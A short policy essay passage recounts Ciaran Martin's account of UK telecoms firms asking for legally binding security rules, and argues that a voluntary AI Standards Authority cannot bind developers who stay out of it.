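Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a related argument in Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*. He says that around 2018 the telecoms companies asked the British government to put their voluntary cooperation on a legal footing. Their boards kept asking whether competitors had to spend the same money on security, and a law would let managers answer yes. The companies' main condition was that the government develop the rules jointly with them. Martin also admits that it is very hard to measure well what works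 in cybersecurity, so his support for joint rules is based more on experience than on data.

In his example, telecoms companies wanted to be secure but feared that rivals would undercut them. Some AI developers may be in the same position, and joint rules would help them. But the telecoms companies were asking for rules that would bind every competitor. A voluntary Standards Authority can't bind a developer that stays out, so a member that delays a release to meet its rules could still lose customers to that developer.
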